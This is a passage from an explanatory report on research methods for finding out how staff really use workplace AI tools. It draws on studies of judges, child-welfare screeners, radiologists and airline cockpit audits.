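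The analyst next traces how variation in one function affects the others. Suppose the phones are busy, so a screener runs the score before identifying every adult in the household. On the same day a supervisor, also short of time, relies on the score more than usual. Each change is ordinary, but together they give an incomplete score more weight than anyone intended. "Resonance" refers to this kind of combination.

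The map doesn't show how often anything happens. People asked what "normally" happens may also describe the official procedure instead of what actually happens, and asking for a recent example of each variation helps prevent this. The method requires interviews with people in several roles. It suits an organisation that is deciding where to look more closely, rather than one that wants to measure frequency.

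### Judges who ignored a risk score

Pennsylvania's criminal courts began using the Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. This AI tool adds up points for factors such as age and prior convictions to estimate the risk of reconviction, but judges don't see the total. A small box on the sentencing form reads "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" otherwise. "Additional Information" is a recommendation to find out more about the defendant, typically by ordering a pre-sentence report, which might help the judge identify candidates for an alternative to the usual sentence.

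For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in the state's criminal justice system, 15 of them judges. The interview guide starts with a few minutes on the judge's career, then covers how the judge normally decides a sentence and a case from the past week, and only then turns to the tool. Later questions come in pairs, so the judge describes a case in which the tool changed the sentence and then one in which it had no effect. A judge can therefore say that the tool made no difference without seeming to give the wrong answer.

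Nearly all of the judges ignored the software's recommendation. Two said they consulted it regularly, but neither could recall a time when it had affected whether they ordered a report. Several asked Pruss to show them where it appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview. A log of completed forms would have shown only that the software had delivered its recommendation.

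The most common reason judges didn't use the tool was that it didn't help them. They already had settled habits about when to order pre-sentence reports, and nearly half didn't find the reports helpful. Of four judges who openly supported other risk assessments, only one regularly consulted this one. Some judges did object to racial bias or to reducing a person to a number, and one announced at the start that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But doubts about the tool's predictions usually came up later, once Pruss asked about other concerns. Reassuring judges about its accuracy would probably have changed very little.

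Pruss approached 86 judges, so the 15 who agreed could be unusual. They probably knew more about the tool than most judges, since some of those who declined said it was because they knew too little about it. If so, the interviews understate non-use. Pruss has also campaigned against such technology, and a judge who knew this might have exaggerated their contempt for the tool. However, the state sentencing commission found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool arrived. This finding supports what the judges said, and the interviews provide the reasons for it.

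People in other workplaces may be less frank than the judges. A judge can call an advisory tool worthless with little to fear, but that is harder for a screener who believes that analysts are counting disagreements with the score.

### Asking staff to explain their own statistics

Cheng and colleagues used a different kind of prompt in Allegheny, a calculation of what would have happened between August 2016 and May 2018 if the county had investigated every report with a score of 15 or more. It would have screened in 71 percent of the Black children reported and 51 percent of the white children. With staff making the decisions, the actual figures were about 62 and 53 percent, so staff had cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 9. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a summary by one of the researchers, gives the two gaps as 18 and 7 points,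 based on an extended analysis.

In July 2021 the researchers showed statistics like these to nine screeners and four supervisors and asked how they interpreted them. Most staff thought the score was too high for families with long records of contact with public services, such as earlier reports, criminal cases or publicly funded healthcare, and made allowances for this. Black families tend to have more such records, so the allowances narrowed the racial gap. For most staff this was a side effect, which one supervisor described as "not the intention, just the outcome".

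A table of decisions could not have supplied that explanation, but there are reasons to be careful with it. People can usually find an explanation for a result once they have seen it. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions, when the county was using a newer version of the tool. A technical fault had also produced wrong scores for some reports until December 2017. The researchers used corrected scores in their analysis, so staff were partly explaining disagreements with scores they had not seen. Cheng and colleagues add that anti-discrimination law gives staff a motive to say that race played no part.

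Staff accounts of single reports are more convincing. In one, a judge had ordered the county to look into the family of a child already in custody. The caseworker predicted a high score from the family's long record, got a 20, and still wanted to screen the report out because investigating the home would achieve nothing. Staff gave the same reason for the overall pattern, but here the caseworker had seen the score.

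Interviews can also explain why people stop using a tool. Yeow (2026), in *Sociotechnical Misalignments in Hospital AI System Implementation*, studied a chatbot that looked up rosters, drug information and guidelines at a hospital with about 2,000 beds in Southeast Asia. The 16 interviewees included active and less active users. Senior doctors saw little point in the chatbot because they could find the same information on their office computers. Other users stopped using it after the hospital moved its rosters, the content they looked up most, to a new app that the chatbot couldn't connect to. The hospital shut the chatbot down in February 2025.

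Minutes from 19 meetings helped the researchers get the order of events right. They asked only the team that had introduced the chatbot to comment on their interpretation, and that team had a stake in how the failure was explained. Comments from the doctors and nurses would also have been useful.

### Interviews led by a language model

A language model can also conduct the interview, by text or voice, and choose follow-up questions based on the answers. One employee had to conduct all 98 of Verì's interviews. A model could hold that many in an afternoon, or hold each one whenever it suited the person, and keep a full transcript.

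The main drawback of AI interviewers for this subject is probably that operators who avoid AI tools are among the least likely to accept an interview with one. A study of silent non-use could therefore miss the people it is about. A model may also overlook a hint that an informed interviewer would pursue. When an Allegheny participant talked about not going "super crazy on allegations", only a listener who knew that allegation types feed into the score would have understood the remark. Researchers can brief a model on such details only if they already know them.

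Some people may find it easier to admit an embarrassing habit to an AI interviewer than to a colleague. But a complete transcript is riskier for them than somebody's notes, particularly if their employer runs the software. Whether operators are franker with an AI will depend a lot on who they think will read the transcript.

### Diaries and prompts during the shift

Interviews rely on what people remember days or weeks later. A diary cuts the delay to hours or minutes. Researchers can set it up in several ways:

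- Operators write an entry whenever a certain thing happens, such as setting a score aside.
- They write at fixed times, usually at the end of a shift.
- A phone or work computer prompts them at unpredictable moments, a design known as experience sampling.

A diary entry has to be short enough to finish between tasks. A screener might answer four questions about the last report they completed: had they reached a view before seeing the score, did they discuss the score with anyone, did they run it more than once, and did it change their recommendation?

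Asking about the last report avoids a problem with random prompts, which usually miss brief activities. Suppose a screener makes ten one-minute informal checks in an eight-hour shift. They spend 10 of 480 minutes checking, so a prompt about what they are doing right now will coincide with a check about 2 percent of the time.

People tire of keeping diaries, and the effect on the results depends on the diary's design. A screener might check four scores a day with colleagues, but record 80 percent of these checks in the first week and only 40 percent in the third. In an event-based diary, the daily count would fall from 3.2 to 1.6, and the screener would seem to be checking half as many scores. If the diary uses prompts, the researcher can count the unanswered ones and see that participation is falling, but still doesn't know what happened around them. The missed prompts aren't a random sample,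 because operators skip prompts when they are busy, which is also when they are most likely to take shortcuts with a tool.

Keeping the diary to a week or two reduces the effect of operators losing interest. Starting operators on different dates also helps, because the researcher can then distinguish a change in the workplace from a loss of interest.

Diary prompts take little staff time. If 20 operators answer four one-minute prompts a shift for ten shifts, they spend a little over 13 hours in total, compared with 40 hours for 20 two-hour interviews. The entries contain little detail, but researchers can use them to choose cases worth a full interview while the operator still remembers them. However, answering the same question four times a day about checking may well prompt operators to check more.

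### Hiding individual answers in a count

None of these methods protects operators much if an honest answer would mean admitting misconduct. Researchers can instead ask about colleagues. Nine of the judges told Pruss, unprompted, that judges "don't want to be told by anybody what to do", and none of the nine thought this applied to them. Such a remark could be a safe way of talking about oneself, or it could just reflect a low opinion of one's colleagues. The same ambiguity was a problem for the Chicago survey of students.

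A list experiment lets people answer about themselves without revealing what they did. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees a list of J harmless statements, and the other sees the same J plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many are true of them, not which ones. With J = 4, the harmless statements might be that in the past month the operator has swapped a shift, worked through lunch, attended a training session and taken a day's leave. The sensitive statement might be "I submitted a report with an entry I had changed to get a different score."

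Operators are assigned to the two lists at random, so the harmless statements should add the same amount to the average count in both groups. Any difference should then come from the extra statement, which adds exactly one to the count of each person it applies to. If the mean count is 2.31 for the longer list and 2.05 for the shorter one, the difference is 0.26, so an estimated 26 percent of operators have done what the extra statement describes.

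This protection makes the estimate much less precise, because the harmless statements add random variation. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in both, the standard error is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 46 percent. Asking the same 400 people directly would give a standard error of about 2 points if 26 percent said yes. To match that, a list experiment would need roughly 4,200 people in each group.

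Few employers have that many people using one tool. Even the survey of Microsoft product managers, with 885 replies, would have had a standard error of nearly 7 points, and a screening office with a few dozen staff can't use the method.

The researcher can recover some precision by including two harmless statements that rarely apply to the same person, because the counts then vary less. With a standard deviation of 0.7 instead of 1, the standard error in the example falls from 10 points to 7. The choice of statements also affects privacy, because someone who has gamed the input and for whom all four harmless statements are true would have to answer "five" and give themselves away. The list should therefore include a harmless statement that is true of hardly anyone.

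The estimate also assumes that the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others, and that people count it when it applies. Both assumptions could fail if the sensitive statement stands out. An operator who sees four statements about shifts and lunch followed by one about altering a report may guess the survey's purpose and give a low number to be safe. If enough people do this, the estimate can be negative. Bursztyn and colleagues' warning about such remedies also applies here.

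List experiments deal only with concealment. They suit input gaming, which operators do deliberately and are likely to remember, much better than silent non-use, which they may not have noticed. To estimate how much people are concealing, the researcher can afterwards ask the shorter-list group the sensitive question directly. Suppose 12 percent of those 200 people say yes. The gap between 12 and 26 percent is 14 points, but its standard error is also about 10 points, so a study of this size couldn't rule out that everyone had told the truth when asked directly.

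## Shadowing operators and recording their work

Shadowing means accompanying people at work and writing down what they do. It is a form of ethnography, in which researchers study a group by spending a long time among its members. The researcher can see informal checks that operators might forget or not think of as checks, and can ask about a puzzling moment while it is still fresh. Recordings can capture some of this, and several people can review the same few seconds as often as they like.

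### How shadowing works

The researcher first needs permission to observe operators. Christin (2020), in *The ethnographer and the algorithm*, points out that ethnographers can study only the places and practices they can access. For a workplace AI tool, both the employer and the operators usually have to agree, and everyone needs to settle what the researcher may write down, who will read it and what will happen to it later. Douglas County allowed Eiermann and colleagues to study its child-protection meetings as part of a larger trial of the risk score. Under their agreement, the researchers may not share the transcripts and must destroy the data when the agreement ends.

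The person who arranges access can affect what the researcher sees. If the manager who bought the tool introduces the researcher, operators may think the researcher is inspecting them for the manager.

Researchers also need to know enough about the work to follow it. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent late 2018 going to radiology conferences and vendors' events before they began hospital fieldwork for their study of radiologists, *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022).

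Once on site, the researcher follows an operator through whole cases. In Allegheny County, a case would run from the hotline call to the supervisor's decision. A researcher who saw only the moment when the score appeared wouldn't know what the screener had been planning to do, and couldn't tell whether the score changed anything. Useful notes include the time, what was on the screen, what the operator said and to whom, when the operator opened the tool's output, and what the operator did next. It helps to keep these facts separate from guesses about what they mean. Free notes suit this stage better than a structured form, because whoever designs a form has to know in advance what to look for.

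Researchers should write up their notes on the same day, because a brief note such as "sighs, scrolls back" soon becomes hard to interpret. Lebovitz and colleagues transcribed theirs and added detail each day after leaving the hospital.

They also watched cases in which nobody used AI. Some were diagnoses for which the hospital had no tool. Others would normally have involved one, but it was down or the images came from a satellite location with different equipment. These cases show what operators do without AI. If a radiologist always compares an image with last year's, then doing so after seeing an AI result isn't necessarily a check on the AI.

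Analysis starts during the fieldwork. The researcher codes the notes by attaching short labels to passages in order to find and compare similar ones. In the hospital study, the labels included "pausing to consider AI results" and "quickly disregarding AI results". After drawing a possible explanation from the labels, the researcher goes back to look for cases that might contradict it. Christin calls this theoretical sampling, which means deliberately seeking out people and cases that differ as much as possible on the point in question. Someone who suspects that screeners ignore scores when they are busy would sit in on the quietest shift as well as the busiest. The fieldwork can end at saturation, when further visits produce nothing new.

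### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz and colleagues began their fieldwork in January 2019 at a large American teaching hospital that they call Urbanside. Over ten months they spent more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments, and took notes on more than 1,000 cases. They also held 12 formal interviews and 21 informal ones, which took place during work or short breaks and were often about a case the radiologist had just finished. The radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud because they were training students and residents, so the observers learned more than they would have in the same number of hours at a quieter workplace.

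Each department had its own AI tool, for lung cancer, breast cancer or bone age (how far a child's skeleton has matured). Radiologists formed their own view before looking at the tool's result. In all three departments, the result differed from their view in most of the cases observed, and none of the tools gave reasons.

The lung cancer tool drew circles on CT scans around possible nodules, small growths that are sometimes cancerous. When a circle surprised them, the chest radiologists zoomed in, scrolled through the neighbouring images, changed the contrast and looked up older scans. They regularly changed their diagnosis as a result. In one case, the tool had marked three places a radiologist hadn't flagged. After examining them, he rejected one and added the other two to his findings.

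In breast imaging, the tool marked suspicious areas on mammograms. The radiologists there opened the results too, but usually glanced at each mark and dismissed it. Each evaluated more than 100 patients on a typical day and spent less than three minutes on a case. One said of the tool's output, "It's not worth my time to evaluate it."

The paediatric radiologists judged bone age by comparing an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age. Their tool gave answers such as 11 years 8 months, and they couldn't see how anyone could be so precise. One radiologist put a child between 8 and 9, then saw that the tool's estimate was close to 10. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her original answer. The department rarely changed a judgement because of the tool.

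A log of clicks would have missed the difference between the departments. Radiologists in chest and breast imaging routinely clicked an icon or button to display the AI result, so the log would have shown the same high rate of use in both. The bone-age tool entered its result in the draft report automatically, so there was no click to count. The finished reports would have helped only a little, since a report that matches the tool may just record what the radiologist already thought.

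If the image-viewing software had also logged zooming, scrolling and contrast changes, the burst of activity after a surprising circle would probably have stood out in the chest department's logs. But somebody would have needed a reason to look for it, and in this study that reason came from watching people work.

Lebovitz and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference. All three tools used neural networks and had good published results. Senior and junior radiologists used them similarly, and attitudes towards AI were positive in every department. The chest radiologists differed in the work they put into examining each unexpected result.

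It is less clear why only they did this work. The researchers suggest three factors: whether the tool reduces the radiologist's uncertainty, how much time there is, and how much the other equipment lets a radiologist investigate. A CT scan, for example, offers hundreds of views to search, while a hand X-ray is a single picture. These suggestions are sensible, but the three departments differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which factor matters most.

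The study also can't show who was right to ignore the tool, because it had no long-term results for the patients. In one case, a breast radiologist checked new images of a woman whom a colleague had called back a week earlier. The AI tool had not marked the area that worried the colleague, and the second radiologist judged that area benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient an extra test, but nobody could confirm the diagnosis.

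Image analysis has changed a great deal since 2019, when these tools were in use, so the study is a poor guide to how radiologists treat AI now. It is still good evidence that two departments can open a tool equally often but rely on it to very different degrees.

### Pretence and avoidance in other workplaces

The breast radiologists weren't trying to deceive anyone, but some operators do pretend to use a tool. In *Make way for the algorithms*, Pachidi, Berends and colleagues (2021) studied a sales department that was introducing an algorithm its staff didn't want. The employer was a large telecoms company and the fieldwork lasted two years, according to *Wrenching changes* (2020), an article from Cambridge Judge Business School, where Pachidi worked.

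The company had about 100 account managers who sold to other businesses. They knew their customers personally, took them to lunch and sporting events, and kept track of their family lives. The new algorithm was supposed to find sales opportunities in large sets of past data instead. The account managers said they were using it but barely did. The data scientists who had introduced it hid this from management and declared the project a great success. Management then adopted the algorithm fully, and the account managers eventually lost their jobs.

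An auditor who relied on interviews could easily have got this wrong. The account managers would have said that they used the algorithm, and the data scientists would have confirmed it. Their agreement would have been weak evidence, because both groups had a motive to give the same false account. The researchers spent two years on the project, so they could compare what people told management with what they did.

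Pachidi and colleagues go further and argue that the pretence helped bring about the full adoption of the algorithm, and so harmed the staff who were pretending. The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that staff pretended, because it comes from one company, where the managers might have gone ahead even if they had known how little the staff used the algorithm.

Operators can also avoid a tool without pretending to use it. Christin's *Algorithms in practice* (2017) compares web journalism with criminal justice. According to Stanford University's *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017), Christin observed three newsrooms in Paris and two in New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 gathered information on three courts in the United States and one in France.

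The newsrooms used programs such as Chartbeat, which shows how many people are reading each article and for how long. These programs report figures without recommending anything, so they only just count as AI tools in the sense used here. Editorial managers had the software installed on every employee's computer and encouraged writers to follow the traffic on their stories. Staff in some newsrooms didn't use it, and some avoided it on principle, though an inventory of installed software would have suggested that everyone had adopted it. One writer told Christin that looking at the figures was "kind of stressful". In the courts, many judges and prosecutors also didn't use the scores that estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending or of missing a court date.

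Christin describes three ways staff limited the effect of algorithms on their work: foot-dragging, gaming and open critique. Open critique is easy to find, because people will voice it to almost any interviewer. A researcher is more likely to notice foot-dragging and gaming by watching what happens when staff are supposed to use the tool.

In *Technologies of Crime Prediction*, Brayne and Christin (2021) found foot-dragging and "data obfuscation" among both police and legal professionals. They report that people resented the algorithms because they feared deskilling and closer surveillance by managers. In their view, predictive algorithms move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it. If so, an observer who sits only with the official decision-maker may miss where discretion is exercised. In Allegheny County, for instance, a researcher watching the supervisor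 would not learn which allegations the screener had left out.

### What a recorded meeting contains

Eiermann and colleagues worked from verbatim transcripts of the 41 usable recordings from Douglas County. The transcripts preserve words that an observer taking notes would miss in a fast discussion. The county had randomly assigned teams to see the risk score or work without it, so only some of the 207 reports came with a score. Teams spent an average of about 12 minutes on each report, with a range of one to 40 minutes.

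The transcripts are especially useful because each team that had the score reached a view before opening it and made a final decision afterwards. Measuring reliance requires a decision from before people see the score and another from after. One of these is normally missing, but the transcripts contain something close to both.

Eiermann and colleagues found two decisions that changed because of a high score:

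- A team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse because crucial information was missing. The score was 16. A caseworker then urged the others to reconsider, because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's lacerations.
- Another team had decided against a new investigation of alleged sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. The score was 20, and one caseworker no longer felt comfortable with the decision. The team contacted the colleagues handling the open case and proposed a single investigation covering both reports.

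The view a team reached before opening the score isn't exactly the decision it would have made without a score. The teams knew a score was coming and sometimes made a game of guessing it, so the score may have influenced them before they saw it. People who have just argued for a decision in front of their colleagues may also be reluctant to reverse it, so the procedure itself could have reduced the number of changes.

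The researchers also tested whether reports with higher scores were more likely to lead to an investigation, and found no significant association. The estimated change in the log-odds of an investigation was −0.02 for each extra point (standard error 0.04, 95 percent confidence interval roughly −0.10 to 0.06). The test can't exclude a moderate relationship, because for two reports ten points apart, the odds of investigating the higher-scored one could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times those of the other.

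A clear association wouldn't have proved that the teams relied on the score either, because the caseworkers and the model both used the family's history. The transcripts are better evidence that the teams rarely relied on the score. In them, the teams explain why they are sticking to their decision. "For the most part it doesn't change what I think," one caseworker said.

When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually said that it gave too much weight to the past or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it missed the context. In one case, a team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the parents' earlier problems were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. These are reasonable objections to a model that uses no information from the new report. But the researchers never heard a team criticise a score that matched its own view, although such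 a score would have the same flaws. Teams were probably using some of the criticism to justify decisions they had already made.

The recordings also show what caseworkers misunderstood. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the Douglas County model had no criminal justice data. Some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. These mistakes came up unprompted in the meetings as teams tried to make sense of a score, whereas an interviewer would have had to ask the right questions to discover them.

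Silence is harder to interpret. The screen showed, next to each score, the percentage of children with that score who were predicted to be removed from home, but none of the teams discussed this figure. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may have ignored it, or may have found the differences in the middle of the scale too small to matter. The transcripts can't show which explanation is correct, or whether a caseworker privately thought the score was right but kept quiet because everyone else had agreed.

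A more practical limitation was that the researchers couldn't follow the same person from one meeting to the next, although they could tell speakers apart within a meeting by details such as clothing. A few outspoken caseworkers may therefore have made a large share of the remarks about the score.

### Screens and eyes

Operators who work alone say very little, so researchers can record their screens instead of audio. A screen recording keeps every value that an operator types and then deletes, even if the AI tool stores only the last one. In the example of the screener who takes a father off a report, the recording would show whether the father was back on the report when the screener submitted it. The researcher would also need the phone call to tell whether he belonged there.

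A screen recording also contains a lot that the researcher doesn't need, such as families' names and private messages, but it misses anything that happens away from that screen. An operator who checks the tool's answer with a colleague or on their own phone will seem to have paused.

Eye tracking adds a record of where the operator looked. A camera below the screen or in a pair of glasses tracks the eyes, and software works out where the person is looking. The researcher marks out areas of interest, such as the AI's advice and the explanation beneath it, and measures how often and how long the person looks at each one. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), on the reading of chest X-rays, explains that this is worth measuring because whether a user adopts the AI's recommendation does not show whether they went back to the image to check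 it.

Gaze is better evidence of non-use than of use. If an operator never looks at the output, they almost certainly haven't read it. Eye tracking can therefore detect this kind of non-use even when the operator works alone and says nothing. If they do look at the output, they may be weighing it carefully, or they may be confused by the layout or thinking about something else.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports on physicians who received safe and unsafe AI recommendations in a physical simulation of intensive care. The physicians looked directly at the unsafe recommendations more than at the safe ones and were more likely to stop them. Even with this extra attention, they didn't stop every unsafe recommendation.

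The physicians looked at the AI's explanations about as much when the advice was unsafe as when it was safe. Many seem to have noticed something odd about the advice but didn't turn to the explanation for help. This would matter to a designer who had added explanations to help doctors catch bad advice, and the treatment decisions alone would not have revealed it.

In the simulation, comments from human colleagues persuaded a minority of the physicians to follow an unsafe recommendation. Asking a colleague could therefore make a decision worse, so an observer who sees a conversation about the tool shouldn't assume that it worked as a safeguard.

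*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot with three radiologists and 180 chest X-rays from an existing dataset, 120 of them with a nodule or mass. Software drew boxes around suspected abnormalities and was set to be right 80 percent of the time for both abnormal and normal images. The design is good for testing whether people search less carefully outside a box, but with only three participants, one person's habits could dominate the results. Neither these radiologists nor the physicians in the simulation had real patients waiting. In ordinary work, the pressure of the next case might change where operators looked, and they would have to put up with the equipment for whole shifts.

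### Whether one site can stand for others

An employer could reasonably object that observing one hospital for ten months, or 41 meetings in one county, reveals little about its own staff. Eiermann and colleagues accept that their findings may not apply elsewhere. The findings may also no longer describe Douglas County. After the early meetings in the study, the county updated the score, teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic, and the share of reports screened in fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025.

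The number of sites a study needs depends on its claim. Estimating how often operators ignore a tool across an industry requires many sites, and shadowing is a poor way to cover them. One site is enough to refute a general assumption, such as that people who open a tool's output are using it. It can also show how a workaround operates in enough detail for another employer to know what to look for.

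Comparisons make a small study more informative. Because the three radiology departments belonged to the same hospital, the hospital's general culture can't easily explain why only one of them engaged with its tool. Comparing different organisations shows how much their responses vary. Christin found that some newsrooms dismissed audience figures as "vanity metrics", while others welcomed them as a form of democratic feedback. A researcher who had visited only one newsroom might have thought its attitude was typical of journalists. Christin and Brayne found that police departments, which are very hierarchical, implemented predictive algorithms more strictly than courts did.

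It also helps when separate studies reach similar conclusions. Christin saw judges neglect risk scores, and Pruss later found the same in Pennsylvania with a different tool, mainly through interviews. For *Invisible to Machines*, an 18-month study at several institutions, Anichini, Natali and Cabitza (2024) recorded what radiologists said while reading images with and without AI tools. They too conclude that acceptance depends on the setting. Radiologists came to trust the tools in some circumstances, but sometimes the tools clashed with their standards, partly because the tools lacked the context radiologists use to decide whether an anomaly matters.

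This agreement is encouraging, but the published studies probably overstate how common gaps between official and actual use are. Such a gap makes a more interesting article than a workplace where everybody uses the tool as intended, and researchers may also choose sites where they expect friction.

### Whether the observer has read the scene correctly

Two observers might interpret the same behavior differently. If a breast radiologist looks at an AI mark for two seconds and moves on, an observer may label this "quickly disregarding AI results", and Lebovitz and colleagues call the department's use of AI "unengaged". But the speed could reflect expertise as much as indifference. The radiologist may have examined that spot a minute earlier. One radiologist told the researchers that a mark didn't matter because the same mass had been visible in images from a couple of years before.

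Christin accepts that two ethnographers with the same assignment won't collect the same data, because people respond to them differently and they bring different values and political beliefs. Her remedy is reflexivity, which means trying to identify one's own biases and stating how they may have affected the research. She mentions a thought experiment from the sociologist Mitchell Duneier, who asks ethnographers to imagine how the people who refused to talk to them would react to the finished analysis. The exercise may make a researcher more careful, but readers can't check whether it worked.

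The problem is most acute in autoethnography, where the observer and the operator are the same person. *Making AI Work* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to describe the university employee who condensed data for Copilot, based on the employee's own field notes and backed up by records such as emails. It includes the moment when the employee moved from "The AI cannot do this" to the idea of processing the data first, which nobody else could have observed. It also describes a dispute with a manager who publicly questioned the employee's job title. The account presents the manager's behaviour as the employee perceived it, and the manager might well describe it differently.

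Having more than one person interpret the material is a better safeguard. Eiermann and colleagues kept their two rounds of qualitative analysis independent and used written memos to resolve disagreements. Recordings make independent analysis easier than notes do, because the second analyst can start from what people said rather than from the first analyst's summary. Outsiders could in principle check the interpretation too, but not in Douglas County, where the transcripts are confidential.

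An observer can also make an interpretation testable by asking what else should happen if it is correct. If the chest radiologists depended on their tool, losing it should have bothered them. One afternoon the results failed to load for one radiologist. She messaged the technician, telephoned when there was no reply, and set the case aside while she waited. When she learned that the service was down, she scrolled through the scan several more times before reluctantly writing her report without it. If she had carried on unconcerned, that would have counted against the researchers' interpretation. This evidence comes from only one incident, but it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets a two-second glance.

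## Observation audits modelled on airline practice

A researcher who shadows operators decides on the spot what to write down. This works well for one department, but notes from ten researchers in ten offices are hard to combine. Airlines avoid the problem by giving every observer the same form and training. In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record the difficulties the pilots meet, the errors they make and how they deal with both. The airline can then estimate how often each of these happens. An employer could use a similar audit to count how often operators work around an AI tool.

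### From Delta to a standard method

In 1994 Delta Air Lines had a new course for its pilots on crew resource management, which covers skills such as communication, leadership and sharing out work. Klinect, Murray and colleagues recount in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* that managers wanted to know whether pilots used these skills on ordinary flights. Their existing data came from simulator training and line checks, in which an examiner flies along to assess the pilots, so Delta and the University of Texas sent observers on more than 450 scheduled flights within three months. The university's work on the method began in 1991, according to *Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)*, a 2002 manual from the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO.

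Continental Airlines held the first full audit in its current form in 1996. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that the airline learned it had problems with its checklists and no clear guidelines on when to abandon a landing. It set up committees to address these problems and gave all its pilots a one-day course. A second audit in 2000 found 70 percent fewer approaches that failed the airline's stability criteria. That figure comes from a Continental manager, and without a comparison airline it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement was due to the audit.

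### Threats, errors and responses

The form follows a model called threat and error management. A threat is something the crew did not cause but has to deal with, such as a thunderstorm or a controller's late change of runway. An error is something the crew does or fails to do that departs from what the crew or the airline intended. An undesired aircraft state is a position, speed or configuration that results from the crew's actions and clearly reduces safety.

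Suppose a controller assigns a new runway shortly before landing. This late change is a threat. One pilot then makes an error by entering the parallel runway into the flight computer. If the other pilot notices and corrects the entry, the crew has trapped the error. If neither notices and the aircraft starts to fly towards the wrong runway, it is in an undesired state.

For each error, the observer notes whether anybody detected it, how the crew responded and what happened next. ICAO sorts errors into five types: intentional non-compliance, mistakes in carrying out a procedure, miscommunication, lack of skill or knowledge, and risky decisions that no procedure covers. Most workarounds would count as intentional non-compliance. Observers also describe each phase of the flight and rate the crew, from poor to outstanding, on skills such as managing workload and automation.

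### Terms that pilots will accept

Pilots who suspect a test may put on what the developers call an "angel performance", so LOSA depends on non-jeopardy, a binding promise that nobody will use anything seen during an observation against the person observed. Klinect and colleagues describe several safeguards:

- Management and the pilots' union jointly sign an agreement that the data will be confidential and play no part in discipline, and every pilot gets a copy. The LOSA Collaborative, which the developers set up to help airlines run audits, refuses to work without one.
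- The observer asks each crew for permission. If the crew declines, the observer takes another flight and asks no questions. Many refusals suggest that pilots don't trust the audit, in which case the airline should suspend it.
- Observers leave names, dates and flight numbers off the form.
- The forms go to somebody both sides trust, often outside the airline.
- Pilots hear the results and what management plans to do about them.

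Klinect and colleagues knew of no case, across more than 2,200 audited flights, in which an airline disciplined a pilot over an observation. They developed the method and might not have heard about informal consequences, but if an airline had been widely known to discipline a pilot this way, its programme would probably have ended.

A review for the French civil aviation authority, Joseph and Moulin (2005), in *L.O.S.A.N.G.E*, found that the developers did not guarantee blame-free treatment for deliberate violations. Pilots would need to know about any such exception before agreeing to take part. So would operators of an AI tool, since the audit is meant to find deliberate workarounds.

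### Choosing and calibrating observers

Management and the union each draw up a list of possible observers, and the airline invites the people who appear on both. Most are pilots from the airline itself. The US regulator's guide, *Line Operations Safety Audits* (FAA, 2006), suggests that outsiders should make up 10 to 20 percent of the team, because they notice problems that staff have stopped seeing. It also recommends sending observers to aircraft types other than their own, so that they concentrate less on fine detail.

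In the version Klinect and colleagues describe, training usually takes five days. Observers spend two days in a classroom and two on trial flights, then meet again for calibration, in which they go over what they recorded and correct differences in how they used the form.

In the cockpit, observers make only brief notes in a pocket notebook, because watching someone fill in a form might unsettle the pilots. They interrupt only if they see a serious and immediate danger. If the pilots ask for feedback after landing, observers politely decline. Writing up a flight can take three to four hours. To avoid fatigue, each observer covers no more than about 15 flights.

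The next step is data cleaning. An analyst compares the observer's codes with the written account and corrects any that don't fit. Representatives from different parts of the airline then meet to check the recorded threats and errors against the airline's manuals. If an observer has recorded an error because a pilot omitted a callout that no manual requires, they delete it. The meeting also makes it harder for managers to dismiss unwelcome results, because their own people have approved the data.

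### What observers saw on ordinary flights

Merritt and Klinect summarise 4,532 flights from 25 audits between 2002 and 2006. Crews met an average of 4.2 threats and made about three errors per flight. About 80 percent of flights had at least one error. Crews did not notice or did not respond to about 45 percent of their errors, but only a quarter of all errors led to another error or an undesired state.

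Airlines can compare themselves with this archive. Klinect presented data from one airline whose crews faced threats from air traffic control more often than the archive average (61 percent of flights against 54 percent) but mismanaged a smaller share of them (8 percent against 14 percent).

Such comparisons assume that observers at different airlines apply the codes in the same way. *Drawing the Line* (Darby, 2012) reports that observers in IranAir's first audit, in 2009, recorded a threat on 73 percent of flights and an error on 94 percent, with as many as 20 errors on one flight. In the archive, 97 percent of flights had a threat and about 80 percent had an error. IranAir's crews may have met fewer threats and made more errors, but its observers may also have been stricter about errors and more likely to overlook threats. A second audit at IranAir found improvement in every category of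 error, which is more informative if the observers' standards stayed the same.

### How crews handled cockpit automation

An autopilot acts on pilots' instructions, whereas most AI tools give advice, but the way pilots check and correct it has much in common with the behaviours in question here. For the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG*, a joint group of regulators, industry representatives and researchers analysed LOSA data from 9,155 flights and read more than 2,200 observers' accounts of flights on which the crew's use of automation was notably bad or outstanding.

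Pilots type the route, weights and other data into a flight management system, the computer that guides the autopilot. Procedures usually require them to cross-check these entries. The working group found that crews commonly skipped all or part of this check. Observers sometimes rated a crew as high-performing just because it did the checks as written.

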